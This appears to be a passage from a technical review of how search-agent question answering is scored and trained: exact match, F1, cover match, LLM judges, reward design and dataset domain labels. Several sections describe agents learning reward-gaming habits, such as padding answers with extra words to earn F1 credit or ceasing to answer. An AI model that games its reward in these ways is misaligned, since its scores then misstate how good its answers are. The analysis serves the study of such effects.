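Chen and colleagues scored the same ReSearch answers by exact match and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are the percentage scores for the agents they trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

| Dataset | Exact match, 7B | Judge, 7B | Difference | Exact match, 32B | Judge, 32B | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 43.5 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 46.7 | 67.7 | 21.0 |
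| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.6 | 54.2 | 6.6 | 44.9 | 50.3 | 5.4 |
| MuSiQue | 22.3 | 33.4 | 11.1 | 26.4 | 38.6 | 12.2 |
| Bamboogle | 42.4 | 54.4 | 12.0 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 10.4 |

Exact-match and judge scores differ by 5 to 21 points, and the gap depends far more on the dataset than on model size. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted at least 36% of the smaller agent's non-matching answers. This agent scores higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA by exact match, but lower by the judge.

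The paper's main result holds under both scores. At 7 billion parameters, ReSearch beats the best untrained method by an average of 15.8 points on exact match and 17.6 with the judge. When methods are closer, their ranking can depend on which score is used. On HotpotQA, a single round of retrieval beats the prompting method IRCoT by 31.9% to 30.3% on exact match, but loses by 49.6% to 52.1% with the judge. The ranking of these two methods also differs between the scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

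The choice of score can also change which agent ranks first. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports both F1 and a judge's score for an agent trained on the live web. On F1, its agent scores lower than a Search-R1 agent on Natural Questions (39.6 versus 45.4) and HotpotQA (52.8 versus 55.9). On the judge's score, it is ahead on both Natural Questions (61.9 versus 60.0) and HotpotQA (64.3 versus 63.0). The paper calls the judge the more reliable measure and DeepResearcher the best agent on all seven datasets. On these two datasets, that ranking depends on using the judge's score and on leads of about ten and seven questions out of 512. Human labels could show which score is right, but the comparison has none.

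Cover match scores are closer to the judge's scores than exact match scores are, at least for R1-Searcher. Song and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 63.6% on cover match and 65.0% with the judge on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 28.2% and 31.4% on MuSiQue.

All three projects used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but with different prompts. Song and colleagues ask the judge whether the prediction "fully aligns with the meaning and key information" of the gold answer. Chen and colleagues ask whether it has the same meaning as at least one answer on a list. Judge scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, just as F1 scores from different programs can't.

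### How judges go wrong

A scorer can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of an agent's answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the scorer rejects, and *l* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

score = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *l*

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) estimates both error rates for several scorers. Two annotators looked up the facts for each answer without seeing the gold answers, and 384 answers ended up with a clear label. The questions came from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the answers from five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. All the judges ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Because some scorers give partial credit, the table shows average credit rather than counts.

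| Scorer | Credit withheld from right answers (*s*) | Credit given to wrong answers (*l*) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Cover match | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BEM | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 |

FactForm, the team's own grader, accepts an answer that agrees with a gold answer and otherwise checks it against a short note that a language model compiled from Wikipedia. The very high *s* for exact match is probably due to chatbots answering in sentences. However, exact match still rejected 42% of correct answers in an earlier pilot, where the prompt required a concise answer.

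The judges here erred mostly by rejecting right answers, although critics often call judges lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the same pattern when people checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge had rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones.

Model judges are more lenient with long answers and with answers that list several things. Among the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples in the prompt, Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong ones containing claims they could not trace to a source. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these, while GPT-4 accepted nine. InstructGPT also rated its own answers without examples above those with examples (77.1% to 67.8%), while people ranked them the other way round. In the study by Ho and colleagues, the Qwen judge's verdicts had a correlation with people's of 0.90 when the answer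 was a number but only 0.35 when it was a job. One question asked which profession two men shared, and the gold answer was "actor". The judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human annotator rejected.

Changing the judge can change which model ranks higher. On Quoref, the Llama judge gives Mistral 7B 80.5% and Qwen 2 7B 64.2%, while the Qwen judge gives them 57.9% and 61.1%. When Ho and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompt, their best judge's correlation with human judgments rose only from 0.85 to 0.88, but their weakest judge's rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Their conclusion that the prompt's wording matters little is therefore fair for their best judge, but less so for their weakest. Judges also differ in how many answers they decline to score. Feng and colleagues found that, under the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score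 8% to 13% of the answers and DeepSeek about 0.5%.

*BrowserAgent* (2025) reports both exact match and a vote of several judge models on six of the seven standard datasets. A vote should reduce the influence of any one model, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. Feng and colleagues make the same point about averaging repeated runs of one judge.

Cost is a weaker objection to using a judge than it used to be. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer for a judge that scored each answer twice. At that price, judging one agent's answers to all of the roughly 51,000 questions in the seven test sets would cost about $40. Judging only the answers that fail exact match would cost less, and Ho and colleagues found that it gives nearly the same scores.

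A more serious problem is that papers rely on error rates measured in other studies. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) justifies its HotpotQA judge with a 98% agreement rate from a 2024 study, but it runs the judge's prompt on GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that the study could not have tested. The rate can also change with the task. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a person agreed on whether the model had declined to answer in only 84 of 100 responses.

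*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem for agents. A judge's errors can depend on the trajectory it reads (the record of what the agent did), so an error rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. By the formula above, two equally accurate agents will get different scores if *s* or *l* differs between them. The paper proposes that people check a random sample of answers, and that researchers report a set of possible ranks when the evidence does not settle the order. This proposal has not yet been tested with live judges. The problem is probably smaller for short final answers, since many judges are not shown the searches, but a judge can still treat one agent's phrasing differently from another's.

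### Wrong and outdated gold answers

A judge that sees only the gold answer repeats any mistakes in it. The prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents, tells the judge not to argue for any answer other than the gold answer. This keeps the judge from rejecting a correct gold answer because of its own factual errors, but it also makes the judge follow a wrong one. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset labeled incorrect but their annotators judged correct. Judges with only the gold answers gave these an average credit of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

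An answer that matches the gold answer is usually correct, at least on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but one that doesn't match may well be correct too. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the answers accepted under the dataset's labels were factually wrong, while about 30% of those rejected were right.

Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of their 200 initial questions, nearly a fifth, because the gold answer was wrong. The share in the full datasets is lower if, as seems likely, the sample over-represents mismatches. Correcting gold answers takes judgement as well as labour. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes how a retrieval benchmark was revised by hand because some gold answers had no support in the given Wikipedia pages and some correct answers were missing from the lists. The revisers needed a separate category for debatable answers.

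Other gold answers were correct when written but may now be out of date. Natural Questions includes a question about when the next episode of *iZombie* airs, and both "February 26, 2018" and "May 07, 2018" are right, depending on when someone asks. An agent that searches today's web may find a newer answer than the dataset's and lose the point under exact match, F1 or a judge. Zheng and colleagues removed time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple, from their training data, but drew most of their test questions at random from the standard datasets. Giving the judge current Wikipedia pages as evidence doesn't solve the problem, because they may not describe the time the question refers to. Bulian and colleagues suggest recording the date and place at which annotators wrote each answer, which would at least let a judge tell an outdated answer from a wrong one.

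### When exact match still ranks agents correctly

Exact match costs almost nothing, and anyone with the same answers and the same program gets the same number years later. It also rarely accepts an answer that disagrees with the gold one. When *l* is close to zero, the formula reduces to

exact match = *a* × (1 − *s*)

The factor 1 − *s* is the match rate, the share of right answers that match a gold answer. If two agents have the same match rate, exact match ranks them correctly, however strict it is. "The same answer style" can therefore be tested by checking whether the match rates are equal. If they differ, exact match can rank the less accurate agent higher. For example, an agent that is right on 60% of questions with a match rate of 68% scores 40.8%, while one that is right on 66% with a match rate of 58% scores 38.3%.

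In the results from Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match divided by human accuracy is between 69% and 78% for the ten systems that read retrieved passages, but 45% and 18% for InstructGPT with and without examples. Among the ten, the exact-match ranking matches the human ranking on 36 of the 45 pairs and reverses seven, with two ties. The systems in each reversed pair are within two points of each other on exact match, which is six questions out of 301. The F1 ranking matches the human ranking on 40 pairs and reverses three. Leaving out InstructGPT raises Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, from 0.23 to 0.66 for exact match and from 0.37 to 0.84 for F1. The three span-copying systems that Bulian and colleagues tested on SQuAD also rank in the same order under exact match, F1 and human ratings.

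ReSearch has no human labels, but the judge's verdicts can replace them. On HotpotQA, the four trained agents of Chen and colleagues have match rates of 67% to 69%, so exact match should compare them fairly. IRCoT's match rate is lower, at 58% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 51% with the 32-billion-parameter one, so exact match understates its performance. The judge's errors affect these rates, so differences of one or two points mean little.

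More flexible gold answers can make string matching less dependent on style. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested seven systems on 444 questions from an older competition, whose gold answers are patterns that allow different wordings. Matching against these patterns still undercounted right answers by about ten points on average, but apart from the two versions of InstructGPT, the systems ranked exactly as they did under human judgment.

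Most papers on search agents publish neither human labels nor match rates, so readers have to infer how agents phrase their answers from the experimental set-up. Agents with the same prompt, training questions and reward probably phrase their answers similarly, but an agent and its untrained baseline may phrase theirs differently, because training against gold answers can also teach the agent the format of those answers.

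## Training on one score and reporting another

The score used as the reward affects what an agent learns to do, unlike the reported score, which only affects how readers judge its answers. Many papers use one score for both, as Search-R1 does with exact match. If an agent is trained and evaluated on token F1, a higher score can mean that its answers are better or that it has learned habits that earn partial credit, such as adding a likely extra word. Scoring the same answers a second way helps distinguish between these explanations.

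Other papers train on one score and report another. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward F1, which they consider a smoother signal than a right-or-wrong score, but report answer accuracy. It is unsettled whether F1 is a better reward than exact match. Three teams have trained otherwise similar agents on different scores, and plain F1 beat exact match in two of the comparisons and lost in the third.

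### Five failed attempts under two rewards

The argument for F1 is clearest in GRPO, where an agent learns only from differences between the rewards of its attempts at the same question. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the MuSiQue question about who succeeded the first President of Namibia, and five at a question that asks for a date.

| Gold answer | Attempt | Exact-match reward | Advantage | F1 reward | Advantage |
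|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hifikepunye Pohamba | President Hifikepunye Pohamba | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.40 |
| | Pohamba | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +1.03 |
| | Sam Nujoma | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| | Hage Geingob | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| | no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| June 4, 1925 | June 4, 1926 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +1.22 |
| | May 4, 1925 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +1.22 |
| | 1926 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
| | 1931 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
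| | no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |

Under exact match, all ten attempts score 0, so the agent learns nothing, even though two attempts named the right man. Under F1, training on the first group works as intended, making the two right answers more probable and the other three attempts less probable.

In the second group, both of the rewarded dates are wrong, yet each gets an advantage of +1.22, the same as each of two perfect answers out of five would get. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards, so partial credit of 0.67 has the same effect as full credit when no attempt in the group did better.

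Groups without any exact match can be very common early in training. If an agent matches exactly on a share *p* of its attempts, and all questions are equally hard, a group of five attempts contains no match with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, by a team at Leiden University, *p* was between 4.5% and 4.8% at the start of training, so about 79% of groups would contain no match. At 21%, roughly the best rate these agents reached in training, the figure would be 31%. Both figures would be higher in practice because real questions vary in difficulty. Larger groups would reduce them; with 16 attempts instead of five, the starting figure would be about 46%.

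*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives an extreme case from mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model was trained on hard competition problems, with eight attempts per problem and a right-or-wrong reward. In about 70% of the training steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing, but it still improved by learning from the remaining steps.

### Three rewards at two model sizes

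Xu and colleagues ran the fullest comparison in the Search-R1 setting. They kept Search-R1's training questions, corpus and retriever, and started from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Their prompt left out the instruction to reason before each action. Each agent trained for 600 steps under PPO, with one attempt per question. Only the reward varied: exact match, F1, or F1 with two penalties,

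reward = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer]

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the episode and 0 otherwise. An entirely wrong answer after a search gets 0, an episode with a search but no answer gets −0.1, and an episode with neither gets −0.2. A perfect answer from memory gets 0.9.

The first three score columns below give exact match and the last three give F1. The column headings name the training reward.

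| Test set | Exact match: trained on exact match | Exact match: trained on F1 | Exact match: trained on F1 with penalties | F1: trained on exact match | F1: trained on F1 | F1: trained on F1 with penalties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions, 7B | 0.463 | 0.404 | 0.483 | 0.570 | 0.506 | 0.588 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.640 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.736 |
| PopQA, 7B | 0.458 | 0.406 | 0.441 | 0.512 | 0.484 | 0.508 |
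| HotpotQA, 7B | 0.427 | 0.382 | 0.434 | 0.530 | 0.495 | 0.554 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7B | 0.360 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.416 | 0.485 |
| MuSiQue, 7B | 0.156 | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Bamboogle, 7B | 0.453 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.489 | 0.445 | 0.545 |
| Average, 7B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 | 0.496 | 0.471 | 0.525 |
| Average, 3B | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.400 |

Training on plain F1 gave the lowest average at both sizes, even when measured by F1. Training on F1 with the penalties added gave the highest average at both sizes and on both scores.

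The size of that lead depends on the score. At 7 billion parameters, the agent trained on F1 with penalties leads the one trained on exact match by 0.007 on exact match and 0.029 on F1, so about three quarters of the F1 lead is extra partial credit. At 3 billion, the leads are 0.024 and 0.048, so half of the F1 lead is extra partial credit. For the larger agents, reporting only F1 would show a gain about four times as large as reporting only exact match.

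The lead also can't be credited to F1 alone, because the comparison doesn't include an agent trained on exact match with the same penalties. Crediting the new reward with the whole gain from Xu and colleagues' final recipe, Search-R1++, would overstate its effect even more. At 7 billion parameters, the recipe raises average exact match from 0.403 to 0.442. The new prompt raises the average to 0.422, the new reward then raises it to 0.429, and a change of training algorithm adds the rest. The reward matters more at 3 billion parameters, where it accounts for 0.024 of the total gain of 0.042.

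### Agents that stop answering

The agents trained on plain F1 went through periods when they often gave no answer. Their overall training score fell sharply whenever the share of episodes with an answer fell, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They explain that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one, so nothing in the reward keeps the agent from ceasing to answer.

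This explanation is incomplete because it applies at least as well to exact match. Exact match gives 0 to partly overlapping answers as well as missing ones, so an agent trained on it loses less reward by not answering than one trained on F1. Yet the agents trained on exact match kept answering. The penalties stopped agents from avoiding answers, which confirms that missing answers were the problem but doesn't explain why only F1 produced them.

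Answers were also longer under F1. Over the first 250 training steps, before the instability, they averaged 2.85 in length, compared with 2.42 under exact match. The 90th percentile was 4 under F1 and 3 under exact match. Xu and colleagues don't state the unit, but lengths this short are probably in words.

The F1 formula predicts longer answers. Suppose an answer has *p* words, *c* of which are among the gold answer's *g* words, and the agent could add a word that has probability *q* of being another match. Adding it raises the expected F1 if

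2(*c* + *q*) / (*p* + *g* + 1) > 2*c* / (*p* + *g*)

which simplifies to *q* > *c* / (*p* + *g*), or half the current F1. If the answer so far has an F1 of 0.6, any word with more than a 30% chance of belonging is worth adding. Under exact match, a single superfluous word costs the whole reward.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the extra length lowered the final scores. At 7 billion parameters, length probably explains little of the gap. An answer with extra words fails exact match but keeps most of its credit under F1, so if length were the main cause, the agent trained on F1 should have trailed by much less on F1 than on exact match. It trailed by 0.025 on F1 and 0.031 on exact match. Missing answers fit these numbers better, since they score 0 on both. At 3 billion parameters, the agent trailed by 0.009 on exact match but only 0.002 on F1, so longer answers could account for most of that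 gap.

Penalising an agent's actions can also do harm. Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on search calls, the opposite of Xu and colleagues' penalty for not searching. The agent was less accurate than one trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250 as it stopped making searches it needed. Their final method penalises unnecessary searches only when the answer has an F1 of 1, and only after a first stage of training without search penalties.

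### Where the two scores disagree

In Xu and colleagues' results, the three rewards rank in the same order by average exact match as by average F1, at both model sizes. On individual datasets, some pairs of agents rank in one order by exact match and the opposite order by F1.

On MuSiQue, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained on exact match scores 0.156 on exact match and 0.236 on F1, while the one trained on plain F1 scores 0.148 and 0.245. As one would expect, each does better on the score it was trained on. The exact-match difference is about 19 of the 2,417 questions.

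The pattern reverses on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent trained on F1 scores higher on exact match (0.392 to 0.360) and slightly lower on F1 (0.416 to 0.422) than the agent trained on exact match. Its answers that failed exact match have an average F1 of only 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the other agent. Unanswered questions would lower that average, but the test results do not separate missing answers from wrong ones.

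On Bamboogle, the agent trained on F1 with penalties scores lower than the one trained on exact match when measured by exact match (0.422 versus 0.453), but higher when measured by F1 (0.545 versus 0.489). If the program scored only 64 questions, as the exact-match figures suggest, the exact-match difference is two questions. At 3 billion parameters, the ranking of the agents trained on plain F1 and on exact match also depends on the metric on TriviaQA, but their F1 scores there differ by only 0.001.

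Song and colleagues found a similar trade-off on HotpotQA with two other rewards. The agent they trained on exact match scored 55.0% on exact match and 62.0% on cover match, while the agent they trained on cover match scored 53.4% and 65.0%. The agent they trained on F1 scored higher than both, with 58.0% and 65.4%, so training directly on a score does not always give the best result on that score.

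### Two comparisons that favour F1

Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with the reinforcement learning algorithm Reinforce++. Its average cover-match score on those two datasets and Bamboogle was 60.6% after training on F1, 59.5% after training on cover match, and 39.7% after training on exact match.

The 21-point deficit from training on exact match is uneven across datasets. On HotpotQA, the agent trained on exact match was 3.4 points behind the one trained on F1, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 29.0% against 63.6%. Such a low score on one of its two training datasets looks more like a failed run than a general effect of strict scoring. The rewards also differed in scale, with exact match giving +1 or −1 and F1 ranging from 0 to 1.

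The Leiden study used a smaller model but was better controlled. The team trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a newer model with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue alone. Training used GRPO with five attempts per question, and the search tool returned five passages per query from the 2018 Wikipedia. The three rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with the same 0.1 floor for well-formed answers as in ReSearch. The team trained each version three times, with different random seeds for the question order and the agent's random choices.

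The table gives averages over the seven standard datasets, using each run's best saved version from the first 180 steps. The last column covers only the four multi-hop datasets and counts episodes that used up their turns or ended without a readable answer.

| Training reward | Exact match | F1 | Cover match | Unfinished episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 22.8% |
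| F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 | 12.7% |
| F1 with a floor | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 | 5.0% |
| No training | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 | |

Training on exact match gave the lowest results on all three scores. On exact match itself, it came last for every seed, 1.2 to 6.9 points behind plain F1. The two F1 rewards performed nearly the same, with the version with a floor ahead by 0.002 on exact match and behind by 0.017 on cover match.

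Unfinished episodes explain much of the deficit for agents trained on exact match. Among finished episodes with two searches, where every agent did best, these agents were right most often, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for agents trained on F1 and 34.1% for those trained on F1 with a floor. Multiplying each figure by the share of episodes that finished gives 29.8%, 33.0% and 32.4%, which puts exact match last again. This calculation is rough because it applies the two-search figure to all finished episodes, and because an agent that fails to finish the harder questions will look better on the rest.

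At the start of training, 62% to 68% of episodes hit the 8,192-token limit. By the end, about 1% did under either F1 reward, compared with 10% to 36% under exact match. The team suggests that the limit works as a hidden penalty on length. Under F1, an episode that finishes within the limit can earn partial credit. Under exact match, a finished wrong answer earns 0, the same as an episode that is cut off, so there is less pressure to finish. In the longest set of runs, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 under plain F1, but only from 6.5 to 6.2 under exact match.

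The team's main hypothesis for the weak exact-match results is that, as explained above, too many groups contain only scores of 0, so the agent learns nothing from them. Consistent with this, the parameter updates were smallest under exact match for every seed. But the team did not record how much rewards varied within groups, which would have tested the hypothesis directly.

### Why the results conflict

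In both studies, the losing agents did worse partly because they left questions unanswered. Xu and colleagues saw this under F1, while the Leiden team saw more unanswered questions under exact match.

The Leiden paper tries to reconcile the two results. By its count, F1 was the better reward in two of three comparisons, its own and Song and colleagues', and it argues that F1 does worse only when the model starts to avoid answering. Its own plain F1 reward had no protection against avoidance, yet avoidance did not occur. Since F1 also did better at 7 billion parameters in Song and colleagues' runs, the paper concludes that neither model size nor a reward for good format explains the difference, and it leaves the cause open.

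Model size may still affect whether agents trained on F1 avoid answering. Song and colleagues subtracted 2 from the reward for badly formatted output, and their format rules require a final answer between tags, so their F1 agent was strongly discouraged from avoiding an answer. Without such a penalty, training on F1 led to avoidance at 3 and 7 billion parameters but not at 0.8 billion.

Results are more consistent across the protected runs. Song and colleagues' format penalty, Xu and colleagues' penalty for a missing answer, and the Leiden team's floor all make giving no answer worse than giving a wrong one. In each case, the agent trained on F1 scored higher than the agent trained on exact match, even on average exact match, though the margin was only 0.007 for Xu and colleagues' larger model.

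The training algorithm may also matter. Xu and colleagues compared rewards using PPO. With PPO, the agent can still learn from a failed attempt if the predicted reward was above 0, so PPO lacks the weakness that F1 would correct in GRPO.

But exact match doesn't always do badly under GRPO. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues trained on exact match with GRPO, also with five attempts per question. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an average exact match of 0.433, compared with 0.422 under PPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.315, compared with 0.297. However, training under GRPO often collapsed. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 6.3% on Natural Questions and 4.7% on HotpotQA, the two datasets that supplied its training questions. The Leiden agents began at about the same rate on MuSiQue, so a low starting rate is not enough to make exact match fail.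 Xu and colleagues did not test F1 with GRPO, so it might have done better still.

Exact match may just need more training. Xu and colleagues' PPO runs covered about 307,000 episodes, while 180 steps in the Leiden study covered 57,600. One Leiden run trained on exact match scored at most 0.249 in the first 180 steps but reached 0.318 by step 310, which is higher than F1 with a floor (0.309) but lower than plain F1 (0.352). The team attributes the rise to the longer run and says it can't rule out that exact match starts slowly.

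The two studies also differ in training questions, prompts and response limits, so the cause is unknown. A direct test would be to train the same model on each score separately, with and without a penalty for missing answers, using both PPO and GRPO.

### A steady reward and falling exact match

A reward can also hold steady while the agent's answers get worse. Verma describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose reward stayed at about 0.50 while its average exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% at around step 1,000. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and when Verma doubled the maximum response length, it collapsed again at step 1,416.

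Verma calls this an F1 reward in one chapter, but a later chapter shows that F1 was one of five parts. The reward also gave credit when words in the agent's answer appeared in the retrieved passages, and deducted it for extra searches, repeated queries and malformed search calls. Since these parts were added together, the agent could earn more from the other four while its answers got worse. The fall in exact match is therefore evidence about the combined reward and can't be attributed specifically to F1.

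To address this, Verma multiplied the four additional parts by a factor that is 0 when F1 is 0 and rises with it, so that good search habits earned a reward only when the answer was at least partly right. A separate run with F1 as the only reward did worse. The agent made excessive search calls, training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Xu and colleagues also found that plain F1 failed, but the symptom in their case was missing answers.

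## What in-domain and out-of-domain mean

Whether a dataset is in-domain or out-of-domain depends on what the agent was trained on. HotpotQA, for example, is in-domain for Search-R1, which was trained on its questions, and out-of-domain for ReSearch, which was not.

### Who trained on what

The table below covers the agents discussed so far and some newer ones. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with a language model in place of the search engine. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to search and to criticise its own searches. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIPO, which rewards steps that depend on what the agent has just retrieved. *Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (Hao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiExp, which gives the agent lessons from earlier attempts.

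Each row follows the team's own paper. "In" means the dataset is in-domain for the agent, "out" means it is out-of-domain, and a dash means it is not among the agent's main tests.

| Agent | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Search-R1 | in | out | out | in | out | out | out |
| ZeroSearch | in | out | out | in | out | out | out |
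| ReSearch | – | – | – | out | out | in | out |
| R1-Searcher | – | – | – | in | in | out | out |
| DeepResearcher | in | in | out | in | in | out | out |
| CIPO | in | in | out | in | in | out | out |
| HiExp | – | – | – | in | in | in | out |
| CAFE | out | out | out | out | in | out | out |

Only PopQA and Bamboogle have the same label for all of these agents. Bamboogle has 125 questions, which would be too few to train on. MuSiQue is an out-of-domain test for most of these agents, but it is the only dataset ReSearch trained on. 2WikiMultiHopQA is out-of-domain for Search-R1 but is the only in-domain dataset for CAFE.

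The number of in-domain training questions also varies between papers. Search-R1 used all of the roughly 170,000 training questions in its two datasets. DeepResearcher used 80,000, and the proportions that Zheng and colleagues give imply about 10,000 from Natural Questions, 10,000 from TriviaQA and 30,000 from each of the other two. Chen and colleagues trained ReSearch on 19,938 questions. R1-Searcher's main training stage used only 8,148, after a short first stage that taught the agent to call the search tool. HiExp reused those 8,148 questions and added 8,000 from MuSiQue.

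Even for an in-domain dataset, the training questions may not resemble the test questions. Song and colleagues sorted candidate questions by how many attempts an untrained model needed to answer them, and left out those it solved in fewer than ten attempts. Zheng and colleagues dropped every question that their starting model answered without searching in at least one of ten attempts. They drew their test questions at random, so their in-domain tests probably include many questions of the kind they removed from training.

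Summaries by other teams can get the labels wrong. The list by Li and colleagues that gives TriviaQA instead of HotpotQA for Search-R1 makes the same mistake for ZeroSearch. A reader who relied on it would swap the labels of TriviaQA and HotpotQA for both agents. (The list also gives cover match as ZeroSearch's metric, while Sun and colleagues say they use exact match.)

The labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" in a results table usually describe the paper's own agent and may not fit the agents it is compared with. Zheng and colleagues label four datasets "in-domain" when comparing their agent, DeepResearcher, with Search-R1. DeepResearcher had trained on all four, but Search-R1 on only two. By the judge's score, DeepResearcher leads the stronger Search-R1 agent by less than two points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where both had trained, but by 8.8 points on TriviaQA and 18.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA,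 where only DeepResearcher had. Training may not fully explain why the lead is larger on those two datasets, since DeepResearcher also searches the live web and Search-R1 a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

Guo and colleagues also use this kind of heading for untrained prompting methods, though neither "in-domain" nor "out-of-domain" applies to them. ZeroSearch avoids the problem because Sun and colleagues trained every trained method in their comparison on the same questions.

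### What changes from one dataset to another

The seven datasets all contain general-knowledge questions and differ mostly in how people or programs wrote those questions. They don't cover separate domains in the everyday sense of subjects such as medicine or law.

| Feature | Same across the seven? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Language | yes | English |
| Source of the facts | yes, or nearly | Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata |
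| Kind of answer | mostly | a name, date, number or short phrase; sometimes yes or no |
| Corpus, search tool and prompt | usually, within one paper | Search-R1 uses the 2018 Wikipedia, E5 and three passages for all seven |
| Topics | partly | general knowledge, but with different mixes of famous and obscure subjects |
| Question wording | no | typed queries, trivia, filled-in templates, crowdworkers' sentences |
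| Number of hops | no | one to four |
| Accepted answers per question | no | a single string in some datasets, long alias lists in others |

The word "nearly" is needed because of Bamboogle. Zheng and colleagues describe its questions as needing knowledge beyond Wikipedia, although its creators chose questions whose supporting evidence is in Wikipedia.

How much an out-of-domain test differs from the training data depends on the agent. Search-R1 was trained on single-hop questions from Natural Questions and two-hop questions from HotpotQA. Questions in TriviaQA, PopQA and Bamboogle are worded differently from its training questions but require no more hops. Only the three- and four-hop questions in MuSiQue and the four-hop questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require more.

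ReSearch was trained on questions with two to four hops, and its test questions all fall within that range. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ability it learned is "independent of specific knowledge or multi-hop patterns". HotpotQA's comparison questions give this claim some support, since the training set, MuSiQue, contains only chains. But the paper has no single-hop test, and every question it uses calls for the same general approach of finding one fact and then another.

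CAFE's test questions differ more from its training questions. Its only in-domain dataset consists of questions generated from hand-written rules, while the six out-of-domain sets include typed queries, trivia and longer chains. The agent also learned from Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues had Kimi-K2.5 write corrections and successful continuations for failed searches by the starting model, then trained the agent on the results. The in-domain and out-of-domain labels don't take into account whatever questions Kimi-K2.5 was trained on.

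The search tool can also change between training and testing, but the in-domain and out-of-domain labels don't reflect this. During ZeroSearch's training, a language model wrote five documents of about 30 words for each query. Its prompt contained the question, the gold answer, and an instruction to write either useful or useless documents. At test time, the agent used Google. Natural Questions counts as in-domain because the agent trained on questions from that dataset, even though it never saw a real search result in training.

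An agent can score higher with a search tool it didn't use in training. R1-Searcher was trained with a local copy of Wikipedia from 2019. On Bamboogle, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, it scored 52.8% on cover match with the local copy and 62.4% with Google, where another model summarised the pages. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent generalises to online search. The result shows that the agent can use the new tool, but the score may be higher simply because Google found better documents.

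Hao and colleagues use "domain" in another way. To study what they call domain generalisation, they apply HiExp to mathematics, but they train on mathematics problems first. The experiment therefore tests whether the training method works in a second subject, not whether an agent trained on search questions can do mathematics.

### Questions that appear in two datasets

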